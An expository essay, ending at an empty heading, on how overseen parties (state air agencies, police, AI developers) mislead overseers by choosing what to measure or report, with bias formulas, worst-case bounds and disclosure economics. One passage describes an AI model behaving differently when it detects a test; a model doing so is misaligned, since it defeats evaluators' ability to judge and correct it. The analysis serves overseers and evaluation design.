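# Oversight data whose collection the overseen party controls

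## What coverage control is and how it differs from false data

Regulators, auditors, customers and the public judge organisations largely by data, and in many fields the organisation being judged collects that data itself. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) gives several examples: American states run the air monitors that show whether they comply with federal limits, police officers turn their own cameras on and off, and hospital staff write the records that others use to judge surgeons. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models also test those models for danger themselves. An organisation that collects its own data can mislead the people who rely on that data by choosing what to measure and when, even if every number it records is true.

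Falsifying data is the better-known way to mislead. In early 2016, local government employees in Chang'an, a district of Xi'an, China, stuffed cotton into the samplers of an air monitoring station. They interfered with the equipment 28 times in February and early March, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018), and the head of the district's monitoring unit told the court that the order to lower readings had come from the director of the environmental bureau. On the evening of 5 March, the station's figure for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) fell by 41% in three hours, while figures at nearby stations rose by 14% on average, according to the case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. The court sent five people to prison for between 15 and 22 months.

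Suppose instead that an official wants the same low average and switches the monitor off on the smoggiest day of the month. The record then has a gap, and the average is too low even though every recorded number is true. The Chang'an employees had no lawful way to do this, because the national environment ministry controlled the station and a contractor from another city maintained it. The head of the monitoring unit had to get a key and memorise a password to reach the instruments. An official with authority to switch the monitor off could lower the average without falsifying any readings.

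### Terms

The *overseer* is whoever must judge conduct or safety from the data: a regulator, an auditor, a customer or the public. The *overseen party* is the organisation whose conduct or product the overseer judges, such as a polluting area's own government, a police force or an AI company. A *coverage decision* is a choice about what, where or when to measure, which cases to measure, or which results to pass on. An overseen party has *coverage control* when it makes coverage decisions about itself.

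The same body can be both overseer and overseen. A US state government oversees the factories on its territory and answers to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for its air quality. Overseers sometimes overlook the second relationship. Mu and colleagues took their findings to EPA staff and came away with the impression that federal regulators worry much less about strategic behaviour by state and local governments than by companies.

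A *coverage gap* is the difference between conditions where measurements were taken and conditions where they were not, as when the air is dirtier on days without readings than on days with them. A *second source* is a measurement of the same thing from a source the overseen party does not control, such as a satellite or a household survey. *Adverse inference* is the rule of treating missing evidence as unfavourable to the party that could have supplied it.

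An AI model's *developer* is the company that builds it, and its *deployer* is the organisation that uses it, such as a bank that answers customers with it. A developer saves many versions of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and the tested checkpoint may differ from the one customers receive. *Internal deployment* is a developer's own use of its model, often before or without a public release. The developer reports the tests it ran in a document called a *system card*. A *third-party evaluator* is an outside body that tests an AI system or reviews a company's evidence about it.

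### The five choices

| Choice | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | A restaurant logs its fridge temperatures but never checks its food for bacteria | A developer tests whether a model helps with weapons but not whether it manipulates users |
| Where | A town hangs its noise meter in the park and not beside the motorway | A developer monitors its public chat service but not its internal deployment |
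| When | A landlord measures the noise in a flat at noon, while the neighbours are at work | A developer tests a checkpoint from two months before release and none after it |
| On which cases | A driving school enters only its strongest pupils for the test | A deployer picks the conversations that an auditor may read |
| Which results to pass on | A pupil brings home the good marks and leaves the rest in the desk | A developer runs twelve tests and describes nine in the system card |

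In the last row, unlike the others, somebody holds the missing values. On the night of Diwali in November 2026, when Delhi lets off fireworks, readings of PM2.5 (fine particles, up to 2.5 micrometres across) disappeared from the national record that India's Central Pollution Control Board keeps. The local agency released its own copy nearly a day later, which it could not have done if the stations had been off. *Delhi releases missing Diwali-night data* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that all 125 hourly station readings missing from the national record were above 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre, with a peak of 3,744. The highest figure in the national record for that night was 1,000.

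### Four things it is not

*Tampering* means making an instrument or record give a false value. The Xi'an cotton is a clear case. Spraying water around a sensor is a slightly less clear one. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes it as a common tactic among Chinese local governments. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) reports that officials used "mist cannons", which spray fine droplets to bring down dust, near a station in the province of Jiangxi. The station's figure was false because it was published as a description of the air in the area, even if the instrument correctly measured the freshly washed air at its inlet. China's environment ministry treated the spraying as interference. The country's new environmental code, in force since August 2026, forbids "altering monitoring conditions" as well as fabricating records,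 according to Global Times' *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). A monitor that a city has placed in a leafy park also gives a low figure, but that figure is true for the park, and anyone who knows the monitor's location can discount it.

Tampering tends to leave traces. *Frozen water offers evidence of deception* (Zheng, 2018) describes how the mist in Shizuishan, in north-western China, froze on the walls of the environmental bureau's own building, on which the station stood. Investigators in Xi'an found cut-up cotton masks in an office. False values also have to look plausible next to everyone else's. Fisman and colleagues note that the Xi'an officials sometimes removed the obstructions when readings became too low and put them back when pollution rose. True readings need no such adjustment, and a gap in the record has many innocent explanations.

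Coverage control also differs from lying in a report, where the instrument works and the log is accurate but the organisation states something the log contradicts. Coverage control requires no false statement. If a company tested an earlier checkpoint and its system card says so, the card is honest, even if it reveals little about the model on sale. It would be a lie if it said the company had tested the released version. The two problems often occur together, because whoever summarises a selective record may be tempted to claim slightly more than it supports. But an overseer who punishes only false statements will not stop the organisation from choosing what to record.

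Coverage control also differs from conduct that changes only under observation. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. The tester chose the test, and the cars' behaviour changed to suit it. With coverage control, the overseen party changes what is measured instead of its conduct. Both produce a coverage gap, and they can be hard to tell apart from the record alone. A surprise inspection catches conduct that changes under observation, but it does little about coverage control if the overseen party still decides which rooms the inspector sees.

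Coverage control also differs from the problem often called Goodhart's law, in which an organisation meets a target in a way that defeats its purpose. A call centre that must keep its average call under four minutes can have its staff hang up at three minutes fifty. The system times every call correctly, so coverage is complete, but call length no longer tracks whether customers get help. More measurement of the same kind would not fix that. Under coverage control, the measure itself may be sound, in which case applying it everywhere would give the right answer.

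### Hard cases

A gap in monitoring counts as coverage control if the overseen party chose it, whatever the reason. In September 2013, while lane closures near the George Washington Bridge jammed traffic in northern New Jersey, an air monitor on a firehouse in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days. The EPA attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction. A sudden breakdown is nobody's decision, so it falls outside the definition. EPA staff later offered Mu and colleagues a related explanation for shutdowns elsewhere: local agencies may take monitors offline to service them before an expected pollution episode. Servicing on a day the agency picks falls inside the definition, even if the motive is good. The economists replied that such servicing, if it happened, had caused the monitors to miss the peaks they were meant to catch. The damage to the record doesn't depend on the motive either.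 Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) cites an analysis by the EPA's inspector general in which soot levels were about 4% higher when some daily monitors were down.

A published monitoring schedule mostly falls outside coverage control, because the overseer chooses the dates. Many American sites measure particles only one day in six, since daily sampling costs roughly twice as much, and the EPA posts the dates for the whole coming year. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings as a second source and found 1.6% less particulate pollution around these sites on monitored days than on the days between. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask residents to drive less and pollute less in other ways, on monitored days. Polluters, and apparently the local governments that nudged them, were changing their behaviour under observation rather than choosing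 which days were observed. However, some states did influence the schedule. The EPA set a stricter minimum for fine particles in the 1990s, one day in three, then granted exemptions case by case after states complained about the cost. A state that asked for a sparser schedule and got it therefore had some control over coverage.

Delhi's missing readings are harder to classify because nobody appears to have switched anything off. The national board explained that its analysers were calibrated for concentrations up to 1,000 micrograms when India introduced its air quality index in 2015, and that its software automatically leaves higher readings out of the index. The New Indian Express' *Delhi's extreme pollution readings fall outside CPCB's 2015 data validation framework* (2026) reported that ministry sources conceded the instruments had since improved while the rule stayed the same. Whether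 this is coverage control depends on who is overseeing whom. If the board is overseeing Delhi's local authorities, the overseer excluded the readings itself. If the public is judging the government's handling of the smog, the board is part of the overseen party, and the coverage decision dates from 2015, years before the night in question.

The effect could be large under either interpretation. Kumar (2026), in *When Delhi's Pollution Exceeds the Measurement Range*, counted 255 missing hourly values out of an expected 1,416 across the city's 59 stations in the 24 hours around Diwali night. Replacing each missing value with 1,000 raised the average from 269 to 400. This calculation tests how much the gaps might matter, but it does not estimate the true level, since Kumar had not established that every missing value was above the limit.

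A company that tests only what it believes matters has coverage control even if it is entirely sincere, so the term does not imply wrongdoing. Selective testing can be reasonable, because no organisation can test everything and the people who built a product usually know it best. But the results will omit dangers the staff never thought of as well as dangers they preferred not to look at, and an overseer who has only the results cannot tell why a danger is missing.

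An AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test is a similar case to the Volkswagen cars. The developer may have picked the test in good faith and be as misled as everyone else. But if the developer knows which tests the model recognises and keeps using them, or reports only their results, it is making a coverage decision. The results are then true readings that mislead because the model behaves differently outside those tests.

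### When it matters

Coverage control is very common, and much of it is harmless. A household that reads its own gas meter chooses when to do so, but the supplier loses nothing because the meter keeps a running total. Mu and colleagues name three conditions under which American states could game their air monitoring: an incentive, discretion over coverage, and the ability to predict what a measurement would record. The same conditions apply in other fields.

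Their incentive is strong. A county that exceeds federal air pollution limits must adopt costly emission controls, and new factories there must install the cleanest available technology regardless of cost. In China, city leaders' evaluations depend partly on air quality. An AI developer has a product to sell and a release date to meet.

Overseen parties have varying degrees of discretion over what data they collect. Each monitor that an American state runs to show compliance may typically miss up to a quarter of its required samples in each three-month period, or about 22 days for a daily monitor, and federal regulators ignore the missing days when they judge compliance. Local officials in Chang'an formally had no discretion, so they had to commit a crime to distort the data. They did so, and ministry staff in Beijing noticed the odd readings.

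A party with the incentive and discretion to skew coverage can achieve little unless it can predict the results. An official who had to choose the blank days at random would lose clean and dirty days alike, which would make the average less precise without biasing it. But in many states the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts air quality, so it knows which days are likely to be bad. Some coverage decisions hardly need a forecast, because the roadside is noisier than the park all year round. A party choosing which results to pass on doesn't need to predict them, because it has already seen them. AI developers are often close to that position even before a formal test begins, since a team that has tried a few of the questions on an early checkpoint has a fair idea of what the full test would show.

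## How accurate readings add up to a false picture

A short formula gives the exact size of the error that selective gaps cause in an average.

### The bias formula

Take a set of cases, such as the days in a season. Let Y be the quantity the overseer wants to know for each case, such as the day's pollution. Let R equal 1 if the record includes the case and 0 if it does not. The true mean is the average of Y over all cases, written E(Y). To get the recorded mean, add up the recorded values and divide by how many there are. Since R times Y equals Y on recorded days and zero on all others, this comes to:

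recorded mean = E(RY) / E(R)

Here E(R), the average of the ones and zeros, is simply the share of cases in the record, P(R = 1). The next ingredient is the covariance of R and Y, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. By definition it is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, E(RY) − E(R)E(Y). Solving that for E(RY), putting the result into the line above and subtracting the true mean leaves:

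recorded mean − true mean = Cov(R, Y) / P(R = 1)

The covariance is negative when high values are less likely than low ones to be recorded, which makes the recorded mean too low. It is positive in the opposite case, as when a company runs several tests and reports only its best score. Because the covariance is divided by the share of values recorded, the same covariance produces a larger error when that share is smaller. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, stresses that the identity is algebraic and needs no assumption about why values are missing. It requires only that the recorded values are true, so it applies when the overseen party controls which values are recorded but doesn't alter them.

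Suppose an area has 80 days at 8 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre and 20 days at 30. The true mean is (80 × 8 + 20 × 30) / 100 = 12.4, which is over a limit of 9. If the monitor is off on the 20 high-pollution days, the recorded mean is 8 and the area passes. The formula gives the same error. E(RY) is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and E(R)E(Y) is 0.8 × 12.4 = 9.92, so the covariance is −3.52. Dividing that by the recorded share of 0.8 gives −4.4, which is the recorded mean of 8 minus the true mean of 12.4.

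The agency could bring the recorded mean down to 8.8 by missing only 17 of the 20 bad days, which is within the quarter of samples that American monitors are allowed to miss. If it lost 20 days at random, the recorded mean would usually stay within about half a microgram of 12.4.

### Why more data does not remove the bias

Meng rewrites the error as a product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

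The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between R and Y, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. f is the recorded share, and σ is the standard deviation of Y, a measure of how much Y varies. In the example, ρ is −1, the most extreme value possible, because every bad day is missing and every clean day is present. The factor containing f is 0.5 and σ is 8.8, so the product is again −4.4.

The number of readings enters this formula only through the share f. An agency that skips the dirty fifth of its days for ten years collects many more readings than it would in one season, but their mean is still 8. Meng writes, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves," because the usual margin of error narrows around the wrong number as readings accumulate.

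In a large population, even a very small correlation between a value and whether it gets reported is enough to make accurate readings add up to a false picture. Using a big survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, roughly 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The equivalent random sample size is approximately f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², where f is the fraction of the population that answers and ρ is the correlation. Halving the correlation therefore quadruples the equivalent sample size.

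Vaccination surveys later showed the same effect when compared with official counts. In April 2021, a survey run through Facebook had 250,000 respondents but was only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A poll of 1,000 people, whose organizers worked to make it representative and even lent tablets to people without internet access, came close to the official figures. But careful design does not guarantee accuracy. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 percentage points, and a carefully designed survey of about 2,700 people was still off by an average of 14 points.

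A larger dataset helps when it covers a larger share of the whole. Meng compares an administrative file covering 80% of a population with a 1% survey to which 60% of people respond, and finds the file more accurate unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. The error is zero at full coverage. An overseer in the pollution example should therefore ask for readings from the missing 20 days, since finer readings from the other 80 would not help. The correlations in these surveys arose without anyone arranging them, and an overseen party that chooses which data to leave out can produce much larger ones.

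### Missing at random and not at random

The overseer cannot calculate ρ from the record, because R equals 1 for everything in it. The overseer can instead make an assumption about why values are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the standard vocabulary for these assumptions in 1976.

Values are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with pollution, as when a lottery picks which days to skip. They are *missing at random*, a weaker condition despite the similar name, if the gaps depend only on things the overseer can see. Suppose cold weather stops a monitor's pump on half of all winter days, regardless of smog. Winter air is dirtier, so the raw average is too low, but the overseer can correct it by averaging winter and summer separately and weighting each by its true number of days. Values are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing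 values themselves, even after accounting for everything the overseer can see. An official who switches the monitor off because the air is bad creates such gaps, and reweighting by season won't correct for them.

The overseer cannot tell from the readings alone which of these happened. In the pollution example, the overseer sees 80 readings of 8 and 20 blanks. A random fault in an area where every day was at 8 would produce that record, and so would an official who hid 20 days at 30. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved the general result in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. Any model in which values are missing not at random can be converted into one in which they are missing at random, by replacing its predictions for the missing values with predictions that follow from the recorded values in the way missing at random requires.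 The two models fit the record equally well because the conversion keeps everything the original implies about the recorded data.

An agency can therefore always say that the gaps in its readings were harmless, and the readings alone cannot show whether that is true. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a satellite, a maintenance log or, in the study by Mu and colleagues, the agencies' own public warnings of bad air.

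### Worst-case bounds

An overseer can work out how wrong the record could be without assuming anything about the unrecorded cases, using a method the economist Charles Manski published in 1989. Let p be the rate of some event among recorded cases, m the share of cases that are unrecorded, and q the unknown rate among those. The true rate is the weighted average (1 − m)p + mq. Since q is between 0 and 1, the true rate lies between (1 − m)p and (1 − m)p + m, a range as wide as the unrecorded share.

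Imagine an AI company that monitors 90% of its models' activity and finds no incidents. Then p is 0 and m is 0.1, so the true rate is somewhere between 0 and 10%. If the models carried out a million tasks, as many as 100,000 could have involved an incident without contradicting anything in the logs. (This assumes that monitoring catches every incident in the tasks it covers. If it misses some, the upper limit is higher.)

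The result would be far more reassuring if the unmonitored tenth had been chosen at random. If two incidents had occurred anywhere in the million tasks, the chance that both went unnoticed would then be only about one in a hundred. So the company could strengthen its case a great deal by showing how it chose which tasks to leave out, without monitoring any more of them. The upper limit would also fall to 5% if the overseer could confirm that half of the unmonitored tasks were harmless.

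The bounds can be too wide to be useful. In *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) examined a New York Times/Siena College poll that reached 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000. The published margin of sampling error was 2.8 percentage points. Their own measure, which allows non-respondents to hold any preference, is about 49 points. Calling more people at the same response rate would barely reduce it, since only the sampling part of the error shrinks with sample size. Dominitz and Manski also derive narrower ranges for cases where the pollster knows something about non-respondents, as pollsters usually do.

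For an average rather than a rate, the overseer also needs a lowest and highest possible value, as Manski (2022) explains in *Inference with Imputed Data*. If no day in the pollution example can be below 0 or above 100 micrograms, the true mean lies between 6.4 and 26.4. The limit of 9 falls inside that range, so the readings do not establish that the area complies. The area breaches the limit if its 20 missing days averaged more than 13.

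### Three ways to treat gaps

Regulators usually need a single figure to compare with a limit, and they have three broad ways to get one. In the pollution example, where the true mean is 12.4, the three methods produce very different figures.

| Rule | Assumption about the 20 missing days | Resulting mean | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gaps | They were like the recorded days | 8.0, a pass | A party that can time its gaps |
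| Estimate from neighbours | They were like the same days nearby, here 26 | 11.6, a fail | A party dirtier than its neighbours |
| Assume the worst | They were as bad as possible, here 100 | 26.4, a fail | The public, at the expense of parties with innocent breakdowns |

Ignoring gaps in the data, as American regulators do for outdoor air monitors, amounts to assuming that the missing days resembled the recorded days. It can also hurt an overseen party whose equipment happens to fail on clean days.

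Missing readings can be estimated from readings taken elsewhere on the same days. Mu and colleagues tried a common method that averages the readings of nearby monitors, weighting each in inverse proportion to its distance. If a monitor two miles away reads 28 and one six miles away reads 20, the estimate is 26, since the nearer reading counts three times as much. Where actual readings existed for comparison, the estimates explained 81.4% of the variation in fine particles. But the method could fill only 38.6% of the missing values, because the rest had no working monitor close enough. At the monitors whose pattern of gaps looked suspicious, 23.1% of missing days had estimates above 15 micrograms, the annual limit at the time.

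Manski objects to treating such estimates as data. An estimate depends on an assumption about how missing cases relate to recorded ones, and testing that assumption on recorded days cannot show that it holds on the missing days. The US Census Bureau copies answers from similar households to fill gaps in its housing survey, and Manski quotes its admission that it "does not know how close the imputed values are to the actual values". The overseen party may also control the records used to fill the gap, as when one agency runs every monitor in a city. The tasks most similar to the AI company's unmonitored ones are its monitored ones, which had no incidents, so the estimate would be zero, as if the overseer had ignored the gap. Mu and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which a high estimate triggers an investigation.

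American law comes closest to assuming the worst for sulphur dioxide from power plants, where the treatment gets harsher as gaps accumulate. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, depends on the share of hours for which the plant has valid data:

- At 95% or more, the plant fills a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hours just before and after. For a longer gap it uses the 90th percentile of its last 720 valid hours, if that is higher.
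- From 90% to 95%, the lenient treatment covers only gaps of up to eight hours, and the percentile rises to the 95th.
- From 80% to 90%, every missing hour counts as the highest reading in the last 720 valid hours.
- Below 80%, every missing hour counts as the maximum potential concentration for that plant.

These plants need tradeable allowances for their emissions, so a high substitute value costs them money. Mu and colleagues note that people credit the strict substitution for the programme's near-perfect compliance, but the plants must also monitor continuously, so the effect of substitution alone is hard to isolate. The rule still has weak points. A plant with an otherwise complete record could shut off its monitor during a brief spike and fill the gap with values from the cleaner hours on either side. And substituting the highest recorded value is harsh only if the record contains some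 bad values. In the pollution example, where exactly 80% of days have readings, this rule would fill all 20 missing days with 8, and the area would still pass. Only the bottom tier, which does not depend on the record, would catch it.

Tests of these rules against a known answer are rare, but Slovenia provided one. About a month before its independence plebiscite in December 1990, a government survey asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Many answered "don't know" to one or both questions. Staying at home counted as a no, and 88.5% voted yes. Molenberghs and colleagues report that dropping incomplete answers predicted 92.8%, while assuming they were missing at random predicted 89.2%, or 88.3% with the help of a related question. A model that treated them as missing not at random gave 78.2%, and the worst and best cases were 69.4% and 90.4%. Dropping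 incomplete answers gave a figure above even the best case because it discarded people who had answered no to one question and "don't know" to the other, even though they would count as a no either way.

Estimation did very well there, but the government had not chosen which respondents would be undecided. When an agency chooses which days are missing from its data, there is much less reason to expect those days to resemble the recorded ones.

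## What an overseer can infer from evidence that is missing

An overseer who knows that a party chose what to withhold can draw conclusions from the choice. If showing a good result would have helped the party and had no downside, its absence suggests that the result was bad. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that under certain conditions this suspicion is enough to make a party reveal everything it knows. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

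### The unravelling argument

Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the label vague or blank but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to reveal the true number.

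The argument has five premises:

- The evidence is verifiable, so the party can stay silent but cannot lie.
- Disclosure is free.
- The overseer knows that the party has the evidence.
- The overseer knows which results the party would like to show.
- The overseer is sceptical, and assumes that a silent party has something bad to hide.

Suppose AI systems come in five equally common safety grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each company knows its system's grade and can prove it. If a company doesn't disclose its grade, the overseer assigns it the average grade of all the silent companies. If all companies stayed silent, that average would be 3, and those with a 4 or a 5 would do better to disclose. Once they do, the average for the rest falls to 2, so companies with a 3 also have a reason to disclose.

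| Grades still silent | Grade the overseer gives them | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The overseer infers a grade of 1 for companies that have a 1, whether or not they disclose it, so it learns every company's grade without requiring disclosure. Under these assumptions, a law against lying is enough to defeat selective reporting. Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist, which has no competitors whose disclosures would make its own nondisclosure noticeable.

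### Where the premises fail

Much of what an overseer wants to know is hard to verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model is safe is more like the doctor's. Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A buyer can't easily check how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so a seller who offers less than a full warranty against breakdowns makes buyers suspicious. A warranty works only for failures the buyer will notice and can trace to the product.

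When disclosure is costly, the unravelling stops partway, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose proving a grade costs a company the equivalent of three-quarters of a grade. Companies with a 3, 4 or 5 still disclose, but a company with a 2 stays silent because it would gain only half a grade by separating itself from the 1s. The cost may be the expense of producing the proof or the damage from letting competitors see it. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, cites research showing that companies frequently redact the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator.

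The overseer may also misjudge what the party wants to hide. Smith describes firms that withhold good news about demand because it would attract new competitors. An AI developer could likewise have reasons both to publish and to withhold a high score on a hacking test, since the score might impress customers who want their software checked for flaws but also alarm a regulator. If the developer doesn't publish its score, the regulator cannot safely infer whether it was high or low.

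People are not always as sceptical as the argument requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would respond to silence, and the more they expected to gain from it, the more they withheld. Real overseers may seldom get such feedback, since they often never learn what a party left out.

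### When the party may have nothing to show

The overseer's inference from missing evidence weakens more when the overseer does not know whether the party has the evidence. Milgrom acknowledged that in his model a buyer can verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know." In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their firm's earnings. In the model Smith presents from this work, a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass as managers with no information.

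Suppose that 50 of the 100 companies in the earlier example have never tested their systems. The other 50 have, with ten receiving each grade from 1 to 5. If all the tested companies disclosed their grades, only untested ones would be silent, and the overseer would rightly assume that their average grade was 3. But companies with a 1 or a 2 would then prefer to stay silent too. When those 20 join the 50, the average of the silent group falls to about 2.6. Companies with a 3 still prefer to disclose, so only the 20 bad results stay hidden.

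The general formula for the grade a silent party should get is:

grade for silence = (pμ + (1 − p)hL) / (p + (1 − p)h)

Here p is the share of parties that have no evidence, and μ is the average grade of all parties. Among parties that have evidence, h is the share that hide it, and L is the average grade of those that hide it. In the example, the grade for silence is (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.5) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.8 / 0.7, or about 2.6. If only 10% of companies were untested, that grade would drop to 1.7, and only companies with a 1 would hide their results. An overseer can therefore learn more from silence by finding out who has run which tests, even without seeing any results.

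The overseer can grade silent companies without knowing in advance which ones are hiding results. Smith cites a 2011 result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that the correct grade for silence is the lowest average the silent group could have under any pattern of hiding. With 50 untested companies, the silent group's average is 2.67 if only the 1s hide, 2.57 if the 2s join them and 2.63 if the 3s do as well, so the overseer should use 2.57.

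The claim "we have no data" is more believable on some subjects than on others. Smith thinks it is much more believable from drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times outsiders can't predict, than from companies that stay silent about their earnings. By the same reasoning, a developer that sells a coding assistant can hardly claim never to have measured how well the assistant writes code, but could more plausibly say it had not tested whether the assistant would hide its mistakes from users.

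### When a party prefers not to measure

The untested companies in the example average 3 but are graded 2.57 because other companies conceal bad results. Any of them could raise its expected grade to about 3.4 by testing in secret and disclosing the result only if it is good. But tests may not stay secret, because staff leave and talk, courts demand records, and some laws require companies to hand over what they find. If a bad result is likely to come out, a company may prefer not to test at all.

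Whether a company tests its system depends on how the overseer treats untested systems. Suppose that every result becomes public and that the overseer allows the sale of any system with an expected grade of at least 3. An untested system has an expected grade of 3, so the company can sell it. Testing could only hurt the company, because the system has a 40% chance of scoring a 1 or a 2 and being banned. If the overseer requires at least a 4, the company can't sell an untested system, and testing gives the company a 40% chance of approval. In this example, companies will test voluntarily only if the overseer refuses untested systems.

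### When the party designs the test

An overseer who requires a test may still let the overseen party design it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a party can gain from designing the test. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report the full outcome to a judge. The same calculation applies to a company that wants approval for an AI system and does not yet know whether the system is safe.

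Suppose that 30% of systems are safe, and that the overseer approves a system if it is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. Without a test, the overseer approves nothing. With a perfectly accurate test, it approves 30 systems in every 100. The company can get more systems approved by using a test that passes every safe system and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, the 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. A system that passes is therefore safe with probability one half, which just meets the overseer's threshold, so the overseer approves all 60.

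The company can produce such a test just by choosing which situations to cover, even if every reading is accurate. If unsafe systems misbehave only in certain situations, the company can test the situations in which four-sevenths of them misbehave and leave out those that would expose the rest.

An overseer who knows that the company designed the test to be lenient can still be right to take the result into account. A pass raises the probability that a system is safe from 30% to 50%, and a fail lowers it to zero. Since 60% of systems pass and 40% fail, the average probability after the test is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before it. This must hold for any test and any overseer who reasons consistently, so the company cannot raise the overseer's opinion on average. The company still benefits from the test, because the overseer would otherwise have refused every system. A fail therefore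 leaves the company no worse off, while a pass wins an approval. It would be a mistake for the overseer to lower the 50% because the company designed the test, since that figure already accounts for the leniency.

Even so, the test doesn't make the overseer's decisions more accurate. Refusing every system without the test would be correct for 70 in 100, and the overseer who uses the test also gets 70 right, by refusing 40 unsafe systems and approving 30 safe ones. An overseer who could commit to a stricter standard would do better. If systems that pass had to be 90% likely to be safe, the company could get only about 3 unsafe systems approved along with the 30 safe ones. In general, the largest share of systems the company can get approved is the share that are safe divided by the probability of safety the overseer requires, here 0.3 / 0.9, or a third.

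The calculation assumes that the overseer knows what the test was and that the company cannot change it after seeing the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow give drug trials as a real case, because companies must submit the design to the US regulator in advance. They also prove that letting the company conceal results would change nothing, provided the overseer knows which test it ran and can verify whatever it does report. The unravelling argument then applies, and the overseer can treat silence as a fail. An overseer who mistook the lenient test for an accurate one would believe that all 60 approved systems were safe, and would be wrong about half of them.

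### When the party picks the best results

A party can also run a fair test many times and report only the best runs, as when a developer tries several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes the top score. Milgrom considered a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who has time for only a few. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. If a company ran twelve comparable tests and reported nine, an overseer can infer that the other three scored no higher than the lowest of the nine.

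Selection of this kind can help the overseer. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger set with the same number of results taken at random. Suppose that each test score equals a system's true quality plus a random error, and that the overseer sees one score. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true quality. But the standard deviation of the best of ten is only about 0.6 times that of a single random score. An overseer who knows that the score is the best of ten can therefore subtract 1.5 standard deviations and get a more precise estimate than one random score would give.

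Selection does harm when large positive errors are more common. If errors follow the exponential distribution, in which most are small and a few are very large, the best of ten scores varies about 1.25 times as much as a single score, so the adjusted estimate is worse. An earlier version of the paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), gives the general condition for errors that are added to the true value, based on the ratio of the error's density to its cumulative probability. Selection always helps if the logarithm of that ratio is concave (curves downwards) and always harms if it is convex. Selection makes no difference for the Gumbel distribution, which lies on the boundary.

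Both versions compare selected scores with an equal number of random ones, not with the full set. Seeing all ten scores would be at least as good as seeing only the best, since the overseer could ignore the other nine. The overseer also needs to know how many scores there were. In the 2018 version, uncertainty about the number tends to hurt the overseer, although a selected score can still be more useful than a random one. The party may benefit too, because selection that meets the condition brings more approvals if the overseer starts out inclined to refuse. An overseer may tolerate selection because a party that can pick its best results may collect evidence it otherwise wouldn't.

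People adjust less well than the theory assumes. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment based on an earlier model by the same economists, found that participants playing the researcher selected results much as the theory predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed from it significantly. Participants playing the researcher always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

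### Adverse inference in ratings of AI companies

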